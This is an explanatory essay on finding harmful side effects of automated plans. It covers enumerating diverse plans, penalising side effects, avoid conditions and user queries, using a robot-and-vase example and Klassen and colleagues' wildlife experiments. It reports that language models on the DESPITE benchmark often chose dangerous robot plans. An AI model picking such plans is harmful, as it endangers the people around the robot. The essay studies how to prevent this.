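# Enumerating diverse plans to find side effects before an agent acts

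## Plans, side effects and the idea of inspecting many plans

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal. A planner is a program that searches for such a sequence using a model of the world, which specifies the facts that can be true, the available actions, and what each action requires and changes. Most planners return one plan, and some guarantee that no other plan is better by a given measure, such as the number of actions.

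Goals leave out things that people care about. A person who asks for a robot to be in the next room may not add that it shouldn't damage the furniture on the way. Any sequence of actions that ends with the robot in the room then counts as a solution, including one that wrecks the furniture, and the search does nothing to avoid it. A possible remedy is to have the planner list many plans instead of one, and to inspect the list before the robot moves. This might reveal a harmful plan that nobody thought to forbid, along with plans that reach the same goal without the harm.

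### A robot, a vase and four plans

The usual notation for simple planning problems is STRIPS, named after a planner of the early 1970s. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), use the textbook definition, in which a STRIPS task is a tuple $\langle F, I, A, G \rangle$. $F$ is a finite set of fluents, which are facts that actions can make true or false, such as "the vase is standing". A state is the set of fluents that are true in it, and all other fluents are false. $I$ is the initial state, and the goal $G$ is the set of fluents that must hold at the end. $A$ is the set of actions, and each action $a$ has three lists of fluents: its preconditions $\mathrm{Pre}(a)$, those it makes true, $\mathrm{Add}(a)$, and those it makes false, $\mathrm{Del}(a)$.

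An action can run in state $s$ only if $\mathrm{Pre}(a) \subseteq s$. The next state is then

$$(s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a),$$

and every fluent on neither list stays as it was. A plan is a sequence of actions that can run one after another from $I$ and that ends in a state containing all of $G$. That state may contain anything else as well, which is where the trouble comes from. Actions can also have costs, and the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. In the example below every action costs 1, so cost is the number of steps.

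A robot in room A has to get to room C. A hall joins the two rooms, and a vase stands just inside it, within reach of A. There is also a way round, through rooms D and E. The model has eight fluents, five for the robot's position (in A, in hall, in C, in D, in E) and three for the vase (standing, stored, broken). Initially the robot is in A and the vase is standing. The goal is the single fluent "in C". There are seven actions:

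| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store vase | in A, standing | stored | standing |
| Enter hall, hitting vase | in A, standing | in hall, broken | in A, standing |
| Enter cleared hall | in A, stored | in hall | in A |
| Leave hall | in hall | in C | in hall |
| Go from A to D | in A | in D | in A |
| Go from D to E | in D | in E | in D |
| Go from E to C | in E | in C | in E |

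No action leads back into A, and the agent must choose there whether to store the vase and which way to leave. These two choices, with two options each, give exactly four plans. In P1, the agent crosses the hall and breaks the vase (2 steps). In P2, it stores the vase and then crosses the hall (3 steps). In P3, it goes around through D and E without storing the vase (3 steps). In P4, it stores the vase but still goes around through D and E (4 steps).

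A planner that minimizes cost always returns P1, because it is the only plan with the minimum cost of 2. P1 saves one step over the next-best plan.

The pattern also appears outside toy examples like this one. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark called DESPITE, with 12,279 robot tasks that each have a known safe and a known unsafe way to reach the goal. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can leave the knife on the table or take more actions to shut it in a drawer. The paper calls the number of extra actions in the safe plan its "safety effort" (for the vase it is 1), and more language models tended to choose dangerous plans on tasks where it was larger. The best planner among the 23 models tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to find a valid plan on only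 0.4% of the 1,044 harder tasks, but found a dangerous one on 28 to 29%. In some DESPITE tasks, though, the unsafe plan is the longer one, as when a robot reheats food that is already at the right temperature.

### Counting what changed

If harmful plans change things that the goal left alone, a simple first step is to count those changes. Klassen and colleagues informally define a side effect as any change a plan makes to the state that the goal did not explicitly call for. A side effect can be harmful, harmless or welcome. For STRIPS, they define a fluent side effect exactly, as either a fluent that was false at the start, is true at the end and is not part of the goal, or the negation of a fluent that was true at the start and is false at the end.

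| Plan | Cost | Fluent side effects | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | not in A, not standing, broken | 3 |
| P2 | 3 | not in A, not standing, stored | 3 |
| P3 | 3 | not in A | 1 |
| P4 | 4 | not in A, not standing, stored | 3 |

"Not in A" appears in every row because the robot can't go to C without leaving A, and the goal contains only the arrival.

Choosing the plan with the fewest fluent side effects gives P3, which is a good result but partly a lucky one. If the door between D and E is locked, P3 and P4 are no longer possible. P1 and P2 then tie at three side effects each, and a planner that breaks ties by plan cost again chooses the plan that breaks the vase. This happens because a broken vase and a vase in a cupboard count as the same amount of change.

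Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their count does not try to single out harmful changes, and they mention that one could give some fluents, such as a broken vase, more weight than others. That would settle the example, but somebody would have to think of the vase to give it a weight, and that person could have put it in the goal instead. Their main answer is to judge a change by whether it stops other agents from pursuing their goals.

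The count ignores, among other things, whether anyone can undo the change. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2021) sorts harmful side effects by seven properties, including severity and reversibility. It classes a broken vase as irreversible, whereas a mark on a wall can be painted over. In the seven-action model above, storing the vase is as final as breaking it, because no action takes the vase out of storage. Adding that action would fix the problem, but the task would then have infinitely many plans, because the robot could store and retrieve the vase any number of times before leaving A.

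### Three ways to ask for more than one plan

Someone could look at P1 to P4 and see which of them is objectionable, with or without a count. Planning researchers specify such a list of plans in three main ways.

Top-k planning finds $k$ different plans such that no omitted plan has a lower cost than an included one. Ordinary planning for a single lowest-cost plan is the case $k = 1$, as Katz, Sohrabi and colleagues (2018) note in *A Novel Iterative Approach to Top-k Planning*. In the vase task, $k = 2$ gives P1 and either P2 or P3, which have equal cost, and $k = 3$ gives all three.

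Top-quality planning means finding all plans whose cost is within a stated bound. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea (2020) gave the problem this form in *Top-Quality Planning* because the number $k$ is often arbitrary. In the vase example, a bound of 3 includes P1, P2 and P3, and a bound of 4 includes all the plans. A percentage bound can include fewer plans than expected. *Top-Quality Planning* tests a bound of 120% of the lowest cost, among others. In the vase example, that bound is 2.4 steps and includes only P1.

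Diverse planning means finding a set of plans that differ by some measure. *Reshaping Diverse Planning* (Katz and Sohrabi, 2020) classifies its many variants by whether they bound or optimise the cost of the plans, the difference between them, or both. If the measure is the share of actions that two plans have in common, three pairs in the vase task are maximally different because they share no actions: P1 and P3, P1 and P4, and P2 and P3. A planner asked for two maximally different plans may return any of these pairs, including P2 and P3, neither of which breaks a vase.

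Skipping the definitions and printing every plan works in a task this small, but quickly becomes impractical as tasks grow. Katz and colleagues describe a delivery problem with two cities, three trucks, one aeroplane and four packages, where the shortest plan takes 20 actions and there are 6,602,112 plans of that length. Half of them use the same actions in different orders, and the other half are those plans again with one truck swapped for another. A top-k planner must list all of them before any longer plan, so if the harmless plan takes one extra action, it will be number 6,602,113 at the earliest.

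### Where the proposal comes from

Showing people several plans predates the worry about side effects and was originally a way to handle preferences the user had not stated. *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent* (2017), for example, describes an interface that displays the top few plans side by side so that the user's choice can reveal preferences that would be hard to write down. *Multiple Plans are Better than One* gives a similar reason for computing a small, varied set of near-optimal behaviours: the objective the system optimises captures only part of what people want.

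Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, connected this practice to side effects. Theirs is a position paper, written for a workshop, and most of it concerns why goals come out incomplete in the first place. Historically, they argue, the same people wrote the model and the goal together, by hand, so the two fitted. The model contained little beyond what the task needed, and the goal covered what mattered in it. A model that a program has learned from data breaks this arrangement, because the person who writes the goal may never have thought about what is in the model. They list six ways in which a goal can end up underspecified:

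1. The person doesn't realise that the side effect can happen. Nobody pictured the robot driving into the vase.
2. The person understands both the world and the model but misjudges how they correspond, for instance how small an object has to be before the fluent "small" applies to it.
3. The person doesn't know which fluents the model contains, and so can't express the full goal.
4. The model has no fluent for the side effect, so no goal can rule it out directly.
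5. The model is wrong about what actions do and makes the side effect look impossible, and the person relies on that.
6. The person has no training in planning and expects the system to fill the gaps with common sense and social norms, as a human helper would.

They argue that learned models make several of these more likely but may also help with the missing vocabulary. A large, general-purpose model may well contain a fluent for broken vases even if nobody asked for one, and an algorithm can then detect that a plan would break a vase before the agent carries it out.

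The proposal to use a set of plans takes up only a few sentences. It builds on *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2012), in which the user picks from a varied set of plans. Klassen and colleagues observe that a person who knows things about the world that the model leaves out might pick a plan that avoids side effects the model does not predict and cannot represent.

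The vase example shows why this claim is stronger than it may look. Suppose we delete the three vase fluents from the model and from every action's lists. The action of storing the vase then changes nothing, so we can delete it too. The two actions for entering the hall become one that requires only "in A", and the model contains only rooms. Two plans remain, one through the hall and one through D and E. No algorithm working on this model can find anything wrong with the first, but a person who remembers the vase in the hall can. The same is true of a model that includes the vase but wrongly represents the robot as passing it without harming it. In both cases, the person gets only the alternative plans from the list and has to recognize the harm from their own knowledge.

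When the person is the one who is unaware, the list has to supply the information, which it can do only if the model has the relevant fluent and the display includes it. "Enter hall, leave hall" would not alert anyone, but adding "changes: vase broken" probably would. A misunderstanding of what a fluent refers to is harder to correct this way, because the person will misread the list just as they misread the model. If the person is unaware that a vase is at risk and the model doesn't represent that risk, listing more plans will not help.

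Klassen and colleagues object that picking a plan may take more human effort than is always available. This seems right, given the millions of equally efficient plans for four packages, and it explains why so much depends on how a planner selects the few plans a person will read. There are also less laborious ways to involve a person. In the talk that accompanied the paper, Klassen and colleagues presented two alternatives to the diverse set: asking the human which features of the world the plan may change, and learning from the human's approval of individual actions.

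No published experiment seems to have tested the proposal by measuring how many side effects a diverse set of plans exposes, perhaps partly because suitable tasks are lacking. The standard benchmarks come from the International Planning Competition (IPC). Klassen and colleagues point out that the stated goal counts as complete in those tasks, which leaves no hidden side effects to discover. They called for safety benchmarks for planners. DESPITE comes close to what a test would need, since each task has a goal, a danger hidden from the planner, and an automatic check for whether a plan triggers the danger. Zhang and colleagues used it to grade plans written by language models, but somebody could also run a top-k or diverse planner on its tasks and count how often the danger shows up among the first ten plans.

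### What the list is for

Such a test would also need a definition of success, because people want lists of plans for at least three purposes, and a list that works for one can be inadequate for another.

In the position paper, the purpose is to choose a safe plan, so the list needs to contain one acceptable plan that the person can recognise as acceptable, whether or not it also contains the harmful plans. The pair P2 and P3 is ideal because either plan will do, and the person never has to learn that a planner choosing on its own would have broken the vase.

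To repair the goal, by contrast, the person needs to find out what they forgot to say, so that the planner can work alone afterwards, and the harmful plan is the useful one. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, define a stated goal $G^H$ as misaligned with the person's true goal $G^*$ if some action sequence achieves $G^H$ but not $G^*$, so a single such plan is enough to prove misalignment. If the true goal is "in C, and the vase intact", P1 proves the stated goal misaligned, while P2 and P3 don't reveal the problem. Showing that a goal is aligned is much harder, because it requires ruling out a bad plan anywhere in the plan space, the set of all plans for the task. A top-quality planner can do this up to a cost bound, but a sample of varied plans can't.

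Seeing one bad plan also doesn't reveal the whole true goal. Someone who sees only P1 will add "vase intact" to the goal and may then get P2, which moves the vase. If they wanted the vase left where it was, they need P3, the only plan that leaves it there.

For the repair, Mechergui and Sreedharan's system asks about single fluents instead of using lists. It starts from a plan that the person has suggested, even one the robot can't carry out. It works out what the person expects to be true after that plan and looks for a robot plan that makes all of it true. If there is one, it asks no questions. For example, someone who imagines the robot steering round the vase in the hall expects "in C" and "standing", so the method would return P3 without asking anything. In tests on 25 IPC tasks from which they had deleted part of the goal, the system needed no questions in 13. In the others, it sometimes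 asked far fewer questions (29.3 on average instead of 55, in the largest such case) and sometimes only slightly fewer (6.4 instead of 7). The method makes the strong assumption that the system knows what the person believes about the robot.

Other methods serve the same purpose. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes a procedure for asking whether the agent needs to avoid or visit particular states. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the user questions a plan and the system turns each question into a constraint on the next plan. This works only if the user and the planner share names for objects, actions and predicates. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses a language model to translate between them. The user adds goals that every plan must meet, and the system explains which of them conflict. A conflict is a set of goals that no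 plan can achieve together, although the goals in any smaller subset can be achieved together. With the door between D and E locked, "in C" and "standing" form such a conflict, and a user who learns this knows that they have to give up either the errand or the vase's place in the hall.

The remaining purpose is predicting what an agent will do. Another system or person already controls the actions, so the person inspecting the plans doesn't choose one. Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues, in *Finding Diverse High-Quality Plans for Hypothesis Generation* (2016), treat plans as hypotheses about a system under observation. Their planner finds the $k$ lowest-cost plans, groups similar ones together and presents one from each group. If the robot minimises steps, P1 has to be near the top of the list. Leaving it out would be a serious error in prediction, although someone choosing a plan would not need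 it.

Prediction also needs a reason to think one plan likelier than another, which a list of plans does not supply. A plan's cost can stand in for its likelihood if the modeller sets the costs that way, and Katz and colleagues mention applications that do so. The link between cost and behaviour is loose for an agent that doesn't choose plans by minimising cost. Among the five language models in DESPITE that found a valid plan on more than 90% of the harder tasks, the share of valid plans that were also safe ranged from 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81.4% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. All five faced the same tasks and had the same plans available, so a list of those plans would have been equally correct for each model and would not have shown which models were more dangerous.

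## The Canadian wildlife experiments: finding the plan with the fewest side effects

A list of plans leaves the decision to whoever reads it. The main alternative is to add a penalty for side effects to the objective that an ordinary planner minimizes, so that a single run finds the best plan and nobody has to read a list. Klassen and colleagues developed this method in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, the source of the fluent side effects counted in the vase example. Any proposal to list plans has to compete with this method, because the benefit of listing other plans is less obvious if a single run can find a harmless one.

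### A truck that leaks oil

The main test case is a small grid called the Canadian wildlife domain. A robot truck's only goal is to reach a factory, and a beaver and a raccoon live on the same grid. All three move one cell at a time and can't pass through walls or one another. The truck leaks oil onto every cell it touches, and the animals can't enter an oily cell. The truck can clean up to three cells.

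The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, its oil cuts the animals off from all three places. If the truck cleans three well-chosen cells on the way, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, though the raccoon has to change its planned route.

Counting changed fluents would treat every oily cell alike. Klassen and colleagues instead ask what the change does to others. They assume that the truck finishes its plan and that some other agent then gets a turn, like roommates who cook one after another in a shared kitchen. A plan has a *goal side effect* on an agent if that agent could have reached some goal before the plan ran and can't reach it afterwards by any sequence of its own actions. To score a plan $\pi$, the method needs a list $H$ of pairs,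 each with a possible goal $\hat{G}$ and the agent $i$ that might want it, and a weight $w$ for each pair. The score is the total weight of the goals that the plan has spoiled:

$$\sum_{\langle \hat{G}, i \rangle \in H} w(\hat{G}, i) \cdot [\,i \text{ cannot reach } \hat{G} \text{ after } \pi\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. With all weights at 1, the direct route scores 3 and the route with cleaning scores 1, for the wood. The weights can also be probabilities. If each is the chance that this agent, with this goal, acts next, then the score is the chance that the truck has ruined things for whoever comes next.

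The raccoon's detour is a *policy side effect* but not a goal side effect, since the raccoon still reaches the fountain. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state it covers, and a plan has a policy side effect if an agent following a given policy would have reached its goal before the plan ran but no longer does. The score has the same form, with policies in place of agents. The route with cleaning scores 2, for the wood and the raccoon's intended path. Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect for any policy that used to reach the goal, but an agent can lose its usual route and still be able to reach its goal.

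This approach can settle the tie that fluent counting left in the vase task when the door between D and E was locked. Suppose somebody else in the building may want to put flowers in the vase. Breaking the vase blocks that goal, but storing it doesn't, because they can take it out of the cupboard. However, somebody has to think of that goal first and include it in $H$. Klassen and colleagues note that $H$ could include every possible goal, which would in principle remove the need for foresight. But a STRIPS goal can be any set of fluents, so even the eight fluents of the vase task give 256 possible goals, and the number doubles with every fluent added.

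### Turning side effects into costs

Klassen and colleagues rewrite the task, or "compile" it, so that its lowest-cost plan is the plan with the fewest side effects. They can then use existing planners that are good at minimising cost instead of writing a new search algorithm. The version for fluents works as follows.

1. The original actions keep their effects but now cost nothing, and they can run only while a new fluent, "ended", is false.
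2. A new action called *end* requires the original goal to hold and makes "ended" true. No original action can run after it, so the final state is frozen.
3. Every fluent outside the goal gets two bookkeeping actions. Its *check* action costs 0 and can run only if the fluent has the same value as at the start. Its *cross* action costs 1 and can run only if the value has changed. Both mark the fluent as noted.
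4. The new goal is that "ended" is true and every fluent outside the original goal is noted.

The vase task has seven fluents outside its goal, so the compiled task has 16 fluents and 22 actions. After P3, the walk through D and E, the planner has to cross off "in A" and can check the other six, at a total cost of 1. After P1, which breaks the vase, it has to cross off "in A", "standing" and "broken", at a cost of 3. The lowest-cost compiled plan therefore begins with P3, and deleting the bookkeeping actions leaves a plan for the original task.

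The seven bookkeeping actions could run in 5,040 equivalent orders, so Klassen and colleagues fix one order in advance so that the planner doesn't search through all of them. The construction adapts a method that Keyder and Geffner published in 2009 for soft goals, which a planner may leave unmet with a penalty. Here the soft goals are to keep everything as it was.

The policy version keeps *end* and replaces the fluents with the entries of $H$. Each entry now consists of a goal and a plan that some agent might follow to it. The compiler works backwards through that plan by an operation called regression, which computes what must be true before an action for a given condition to hold after it. For a condition $\varphi$ and an action $a$ that deletes nothing in $\varphi$, the result is

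$$(\varphi \setminus \mathrm{Add}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Pre}(a).$$

Repeating this for each $k$ gives the condition under which the last $k$ actions of the plan would still succeed. The entry gets one zero-weight check action for each condition. For a beaver that hasn't moved, the relevant check is normally the one for its whole route, which requires every cell on the way to be passable. If no check can run, the planner has to use the entry's cross action, which adds its weight to the plan's total.

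For goals, the planner has to find out whether the beaver can reach the tree by any route, so it plans the beaver's moves as well as the truck's. Once the truck is at the factory, an action called *clone* stores a copy of the state. For each entry in $H$, the planner then restores that state and moves the entry's agent. It uses a check action with no penalty if the agent reaches its goal, and a cross action with a penalty otherwise. One compiled plan therefore contains the truck's journey followed by a separate journey for every animal goal that the truck left reachable.

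### What the experiments found

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues ran all three versions on the wildlife grid and on nine problems adapted from three IPC domains. They chose these domains because agents in them can interfere with one another. According to *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, they made a separate agent of each passenger aircraft in zenotravel, each painting robot in floortile, and each crate-moving hoist in storage. They gave every entry in $H$ a weight of 1. In the table below, the first figure in each pair comes from ordinary planning and the second from the version that minimises that type of side effect.

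| Problem | Fluent side effects | Policy side effects | Goal side effects | Planning time in seconds (ordinary, fluent, policy, goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17, 13 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0.5, 20.2, 6.5, 38.0 |
| zeno-c | 5, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0.4, 12.3, 7.9, 26.3 |
| floortile-a | 6, 2 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 16.9, 9.2, 56.4 |
| floortile-c | 5, 1 | 8, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 18.5, 4.9, 97.2 |
| storage-c | 14, 10 | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 0.4, 7.0, 5.7, 16.2 |
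| storage-c3 | 14, 10 | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 0.4, 163.5, 159.3, 53.7 |

On the wildlife grid, the goal version cut the number of blocked goals from 3 to 1, but planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second. Across the ten distinct problems, ordinary plans blocked 40 of the 52 listed policies, while the policy version blocked 11. Ordinary plans blocked 6 of the 27 listed goals, while the goal version blocked 1. All 6 were in three problems, so the other seven had no goal side effects to remove. Klassen and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and warn that the numbers depend heavily on the details of each domain.

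The raw count of changed fluents is an unreliable guide to whether a plan blocks others' goals. On the wildlife grid, the fluent version changed four fewer fluents than ordinary planning but still blocked all three animal goals. In floortile-a, it did worse than ordinary planning. The ordinary plan had six fluent side effects and blocked no other agent's goal, while the plan with the fewest changes had two and blocked one. This is probably because no robot can stand on a painted tile, so a single change in the wrong place can shut another robot out.

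The last row of the table shows how the method scales. Storage-c3 is storage-c with two extra copies of every object that isn't an agent. The copies are irrelevant and didn't change the side effects. But compilation, which is not included in the planning times, rose from 0.9 seconds to about 50 in each version, and planning for the fluent version rose from 7 seconds to 163.5. Ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds. Klassen and colleagues attribute the compilation time to their implementation, which writes out every action for every combination of objects before it begins, and they think a smarter compiler could do better. Still, the method needs a model rich enough to contain whatever people might care about, and such a model will also contain many objects that don't matter to the task and slow the method down.

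Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on a rich vocabulary is a limitation. They also acknowledge that the method considers only what others can do immediately after the plan, one goal at a time. It ignores longer sequences of goals and agents that act while the truck is still driving. The researchers wrote the lists of other agents' goals by hand, and in a later position paper they suggest that a system might learn such lists from data. They note in their ethics statement that an incomplete list can cause harm, because an agent working to protect the listed goals may disturb more of everything else.

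The scores also depend only on the state in which the plan ends. A plan in which a truck blocks a path for an hour and then clears it scores the same as one in which the truck never blocks it. Klassen and colleagues list side effects that occur before the end as future work. Some harms depend on the whole course of events. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), describe a self-driving car that speeds through puddles. People may put up with one splash but not with frequent ones, and the car's state doesn't record how many there have been. Their system learns to predict such harms from whole journeys that people have labelled. A person reading a list of plans has an advantage here, since each plan shows the whole journey.

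### Paying for a gentler plan

Because the original actions have zero cost in the compiled tasks, a plan with 500 steps scores the same as one with five if both change the same number of fluents, though few users would consider them equally good. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, instead minimise the cost of the actions plus a weight $\omega$ times the number of fluents that differ between the first state and the last. This number, which they call the plan's disruption, includes the changes that the goal requires, so it differs slightly from the count of fluent side effects.

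The experiments tested two ways of finding the plan with the fewest side effects. The exact method adds actions similar to the check and cross actions, which apply the penalties at the end of the plan. The approximate method adds no actions. Instead, it adds a penalty of $\omega$ to each original action for every fluent that the action moves away from its initial value. This is much simpler, but it also penalizes changes that a later action reverses.

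In the vase task, this difference can change which plan the planner returns. P1 takes 2 steps and changes four fluents ("in A", "standing", "in C" and "broken"), while P3 takes 3 steps and changes two. With $\omega = 1$, the exact method gives P1 a total of 6 and P3 a total of 5, so it chooses P3, the safe plan. The approximate method also counts entering the hall, D and E, although the robot doesn't stay in any of them. Both plans then total 7, so the planner may return either.

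Pozanco and colleagues ran both methods on 1,847 IPC-style tasks from 66 domains, with 30 minutes per task. Ordinary cost-minimising planning solved 948. The approximate method solved between 863 and 893, depending on the weight, and the exact method only between 123 and 138. On the tasks it solved, the exact method never returned a more disruptive plan than ordinary planning did, but the approximate method did in 7 to 11 tasks.

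In one task about satellites, the ordinary plan had a cost of 9 and changed eight fluents. Some of the new plans changed fewer fluents at the same cost, and the least disruptive changed three at a cost of 12. In most tasks, though, the ordinary plan disrupted no more than the plan that the new methods found. Even when the weight was set high enough to make minimizing disruption the top priority, the exact method improved on ordinary planning in only 46 of the 123 tasks it solved.

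### Can the same method find the worst plan?

Someone who receives P3 from the fluent version has a good plan but never sees P1, which they would need to repair the goal or to predict what a less careful agent might do. An optimisation that returns one mild plan doesn't help with either task, but a list of plans might.

A possible shortcut is to swap the costs, so that check actions have a positive cost and cross actions have zero cost. The lowest-cost compiled plan should then be the one with the most side effects. This is an inference from Klassen and colleagues' definitions, and they don't report trying it.

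The swap works for fluents because a cross action can run only if its fluent has changed, and a check action only if it hasn't, so the planner can't choose between them. In the vase task, P1, P2 and P4 would each need four checks and cost 4, while P3 would need six and cost 6. The planner would return one of the first three. It might be P1, but the count doesn't distinguish a broken vase from a stored one in this direction either.

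The swap fails for policies and goals because a cross action in these versions doesn't require the policy or goal to be blocked. This is harmless as long as cross actions have a cost, because the planner will use a free check wherever it can. Once cross actions are free, the planner can cross off every entry in $H$ after any plan, even the one with the fewest side effects, so the total cost is always zero. The proofs in the technical appendix reflect the same difference. For fluents, the cost of every compiled plan equals its number of side effects. For policies and goals, the proof shows only that the side-effect score is no higher than the cost. The exact method of Pozanco and colleagues would fail in the same way, because the action that carries a cost in their method doesn't require a change either.

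The policy version looks repairable. A policy fails exactly when none of the conditions computed by regression holds, so the compiler could make that a precondition of the cross action. The goal version is harder to repair because its cross action would have to require that no sequence of moves takes the beaver to the tree, and a precondition can only test the current state. A planner can show that a route exists by finding one, but it can't include the absence of every route as a step in a plan. Finding the worst plan for other agents' goals therefore needs a search within a search. Klassen and colleagues mention a related problem of this kind, Stackelberg planning, in which one player looks for low-effort actions that make another player's task as difficult as possible. They also warn that people could use techniques like theirs to cause harm deliberately.

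Even where the swap works, its answer may be of limited use. The original actions still carry no penalty, so in a building full of vases the planner would gain by touring every room and breaking them all before going to C. An agent that was merely careless would not do this. Limiting the number of steps would bring the plan closer to what such an agent might do, but the person would still see only one plan, showing whichever harm changed the most fluents.

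### Forbidding a harm, or asking about it

Once somebody has noticed the vase, they can forbid breaking it. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies planning with an *avoid condition*, a formula that must be false in every state the plan passes through. For the vase, the formula is "broken". An avoid condition also rules out damage that the agent repairs before the end, which a comparison of the first and last states would miss.

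The obvious way to enforce such a condition is to add "not broken" to the preconditions of every action and to the goal. For complicated conditions, this made the tasks enormous. When any valid plan would do, the planner solved 43 of 573 tasks this way, compared with 271 when it left the task alone and discarded each forbidden state as the search reached it. Steinmetz and colleagues then added methods that recognise earlier when a state can no longer lead to the goal without violating the condition. One of them finds "traps", sets of states from which the agent can't reach the goal without passing through a forbidden state. With traps the total rose only to 279, but the gain was large on tasks with no acceptable plan, where the planner has to prove that every route to the goal is forbidden. The number of proofs rose from 83 to 139 out of 290. Such a proof is useful to someone who has just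 added a prohibition and needs to know whether the job is still possible.

But Steinmetz and colleagues mostly assume that a human modeller writes the avoid condition, so someone must already have identified the side effects to avoid. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), consider an agent that doesn't know which changes its user would mind. They divide the features of the world into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent treats the unsure features as forbidden until the user says otherwise. This can make its best permitted behaviour slow, or leave it with no permitted behaviour, so it may ask the user about a few of the unsure features.

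In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve opening a door, and two of these also involve moving a box that may hold something fragile. To decide which features to ask the user about, the algorithm first plans as if the robot were free to change every unknown feature, and finds that the best behaviour dirties the carpet. It then forbids dirtying the carpet and plans again, which adds the door and the first box to the list. It keeps forbidding combinations of the features found so far until no new ones appear. This produces four behaviours and four features worth asking about. The list leaves out a third box and another door because the robot would have no reason to touch them, whatever the user said.

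This procedure was designed to choose questions, but it also lists plans by their side effects. Applied to the vase task, with the robot's position free to change and the vase fluents unknown, it would find P1 first. After forbidding changes to "standing", it would find P3. It might also find P2, which ties with P3 if only breaking the vase is forbidden. It would never return P4, storing the vase and then walking round, because that is not the best plan under any answer. Someone reading the results would see the harmful plan and a good alternative without the near-duplicates that fill a list ordered by cost alone. In the worst case, the number of planning runs can double with each relevant feature, although in the switch example the algorithm could skip 11 of the 16 combinations.

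Zhang, Durfee and Singh use these behaviours to pick a single question about $k$ features, rather than showing them to the user. For each possible question, the algorithm calculates the most by which another question of the same size could have turned out better, and it asks the question for which this worst-case regret is smallest. They tested it in 1,500 simulated grids with ten carpets each. It found questions as good as those an exhaustive search found, and took less time. It outperformed a greedy method most when there were many relevant features and the robot could ask about only a few.

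A user can answer a question about a carpet more easily than one about a whole plan, but the agent can only ask it if its model has a feature for the carpet. The rule against unapproved changes can also be too strict. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein point out that a user may prefer some dirt on a rug to a robot that takes ten times as long to go round it. They also object that the approach doesn't help when some harm is unavoidable and the agent should keep it small. In their follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for the fewest questions that either lead to a safe policy or prove that none exists, in which case the agent stops.

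### Benchmarks with nothing to discover

We can't easily tell whether any of these methods would beat a list of plans, because the usual test tasks contain so few side effects to find. The wildlife experiments support the remark in Klassen and colleagues' position paper that IPC tasks treat the stated goal as complete. The researchers had to turn hoists and aircraft into separate agents with invented goals before a plan could harm anyone, and even then ordinary plans blocked a goal in only two of the nine adapted problems. Pozanco and colleagues found little variation in disruption across 66 domains, which suggests that a varied set of plans for a typical IPC task would also expose few side effects. That result would reflect the tasks, and we would learn little from it about how the same planner would do in a cluttered house.

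Two newer collections partly meet the position paper's call for safety benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' paper on the DESPITE robot tasks describes EmbodyGuard, which expresses 942 scenarios in PDDL, the standard language for planning tasks, and checks whether a plan is safe by running it in the model. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) uses planning tasks with explicit safety constraints, such as a rule that no block may rest on a fragile one. Every valid plan must obey these constraints, so the tasks test whether a planner avoids hazards that somebody has already written down. Steinmetz and colleagues likewise give the planner the avoid condition. DESPITE remains the closest fit, and there seems to be no benchmark made specifically to measure how many unlisted side effects a symbolic planner can find.

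The wildlife grid and its companion problems could serve as a small test, since the code is public. A tester would withhold the list of other agents' goals from the planner, generate ten plans for the truck, and count how many of the animals' goals are blocked by at least one plan. On the wildlife grid, the first plan from ordinary planning already blocks all three goals, so problems such as floortile-a would be more informative, because the agent's optimal plan there blocks no other agent's goal but a different plan does.

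## The insider-threat study of 2005: finding one harmful plan, blocking it and planning again

Harmful plans are easy to recognise in computer security. If an analyst gives a planner an attacker's goal, every plan it returns is an attack, and the analyst can repair the system before a real attacker finds the same route. Boddy, Gohde and colleagues built such a tool at Adventium Labs and described it in *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (2005). Hoffmann writes in *Simulated Penetration Testing* (2015) that this study introduced AI planning researchers to the problem of finding attacks.

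### An office with a secret document

The tool, the Behavioral Adversary Modeling System (BAMS), looks for attacks by malicious insiders, people who abuse their legitimate access to a system. An insider can combine methods, for instance by walking into a room, deceiving a colleague and tampering with a computer, so the model includes physical, social and computer steps.

The model has 56 actions and 124 predicates. A predicate is a template for facts, such as "person X is in room Y", and filling in the names produces a particular fact. The named objects belong to more than 25 types, including people, doors, keys, files, programs and firewalls. A typical problem uses 200 to 300 facts, including who knows which password and who trusts whose instructions. The team built the model with experts from the US intelligence community, who also reviewed it.

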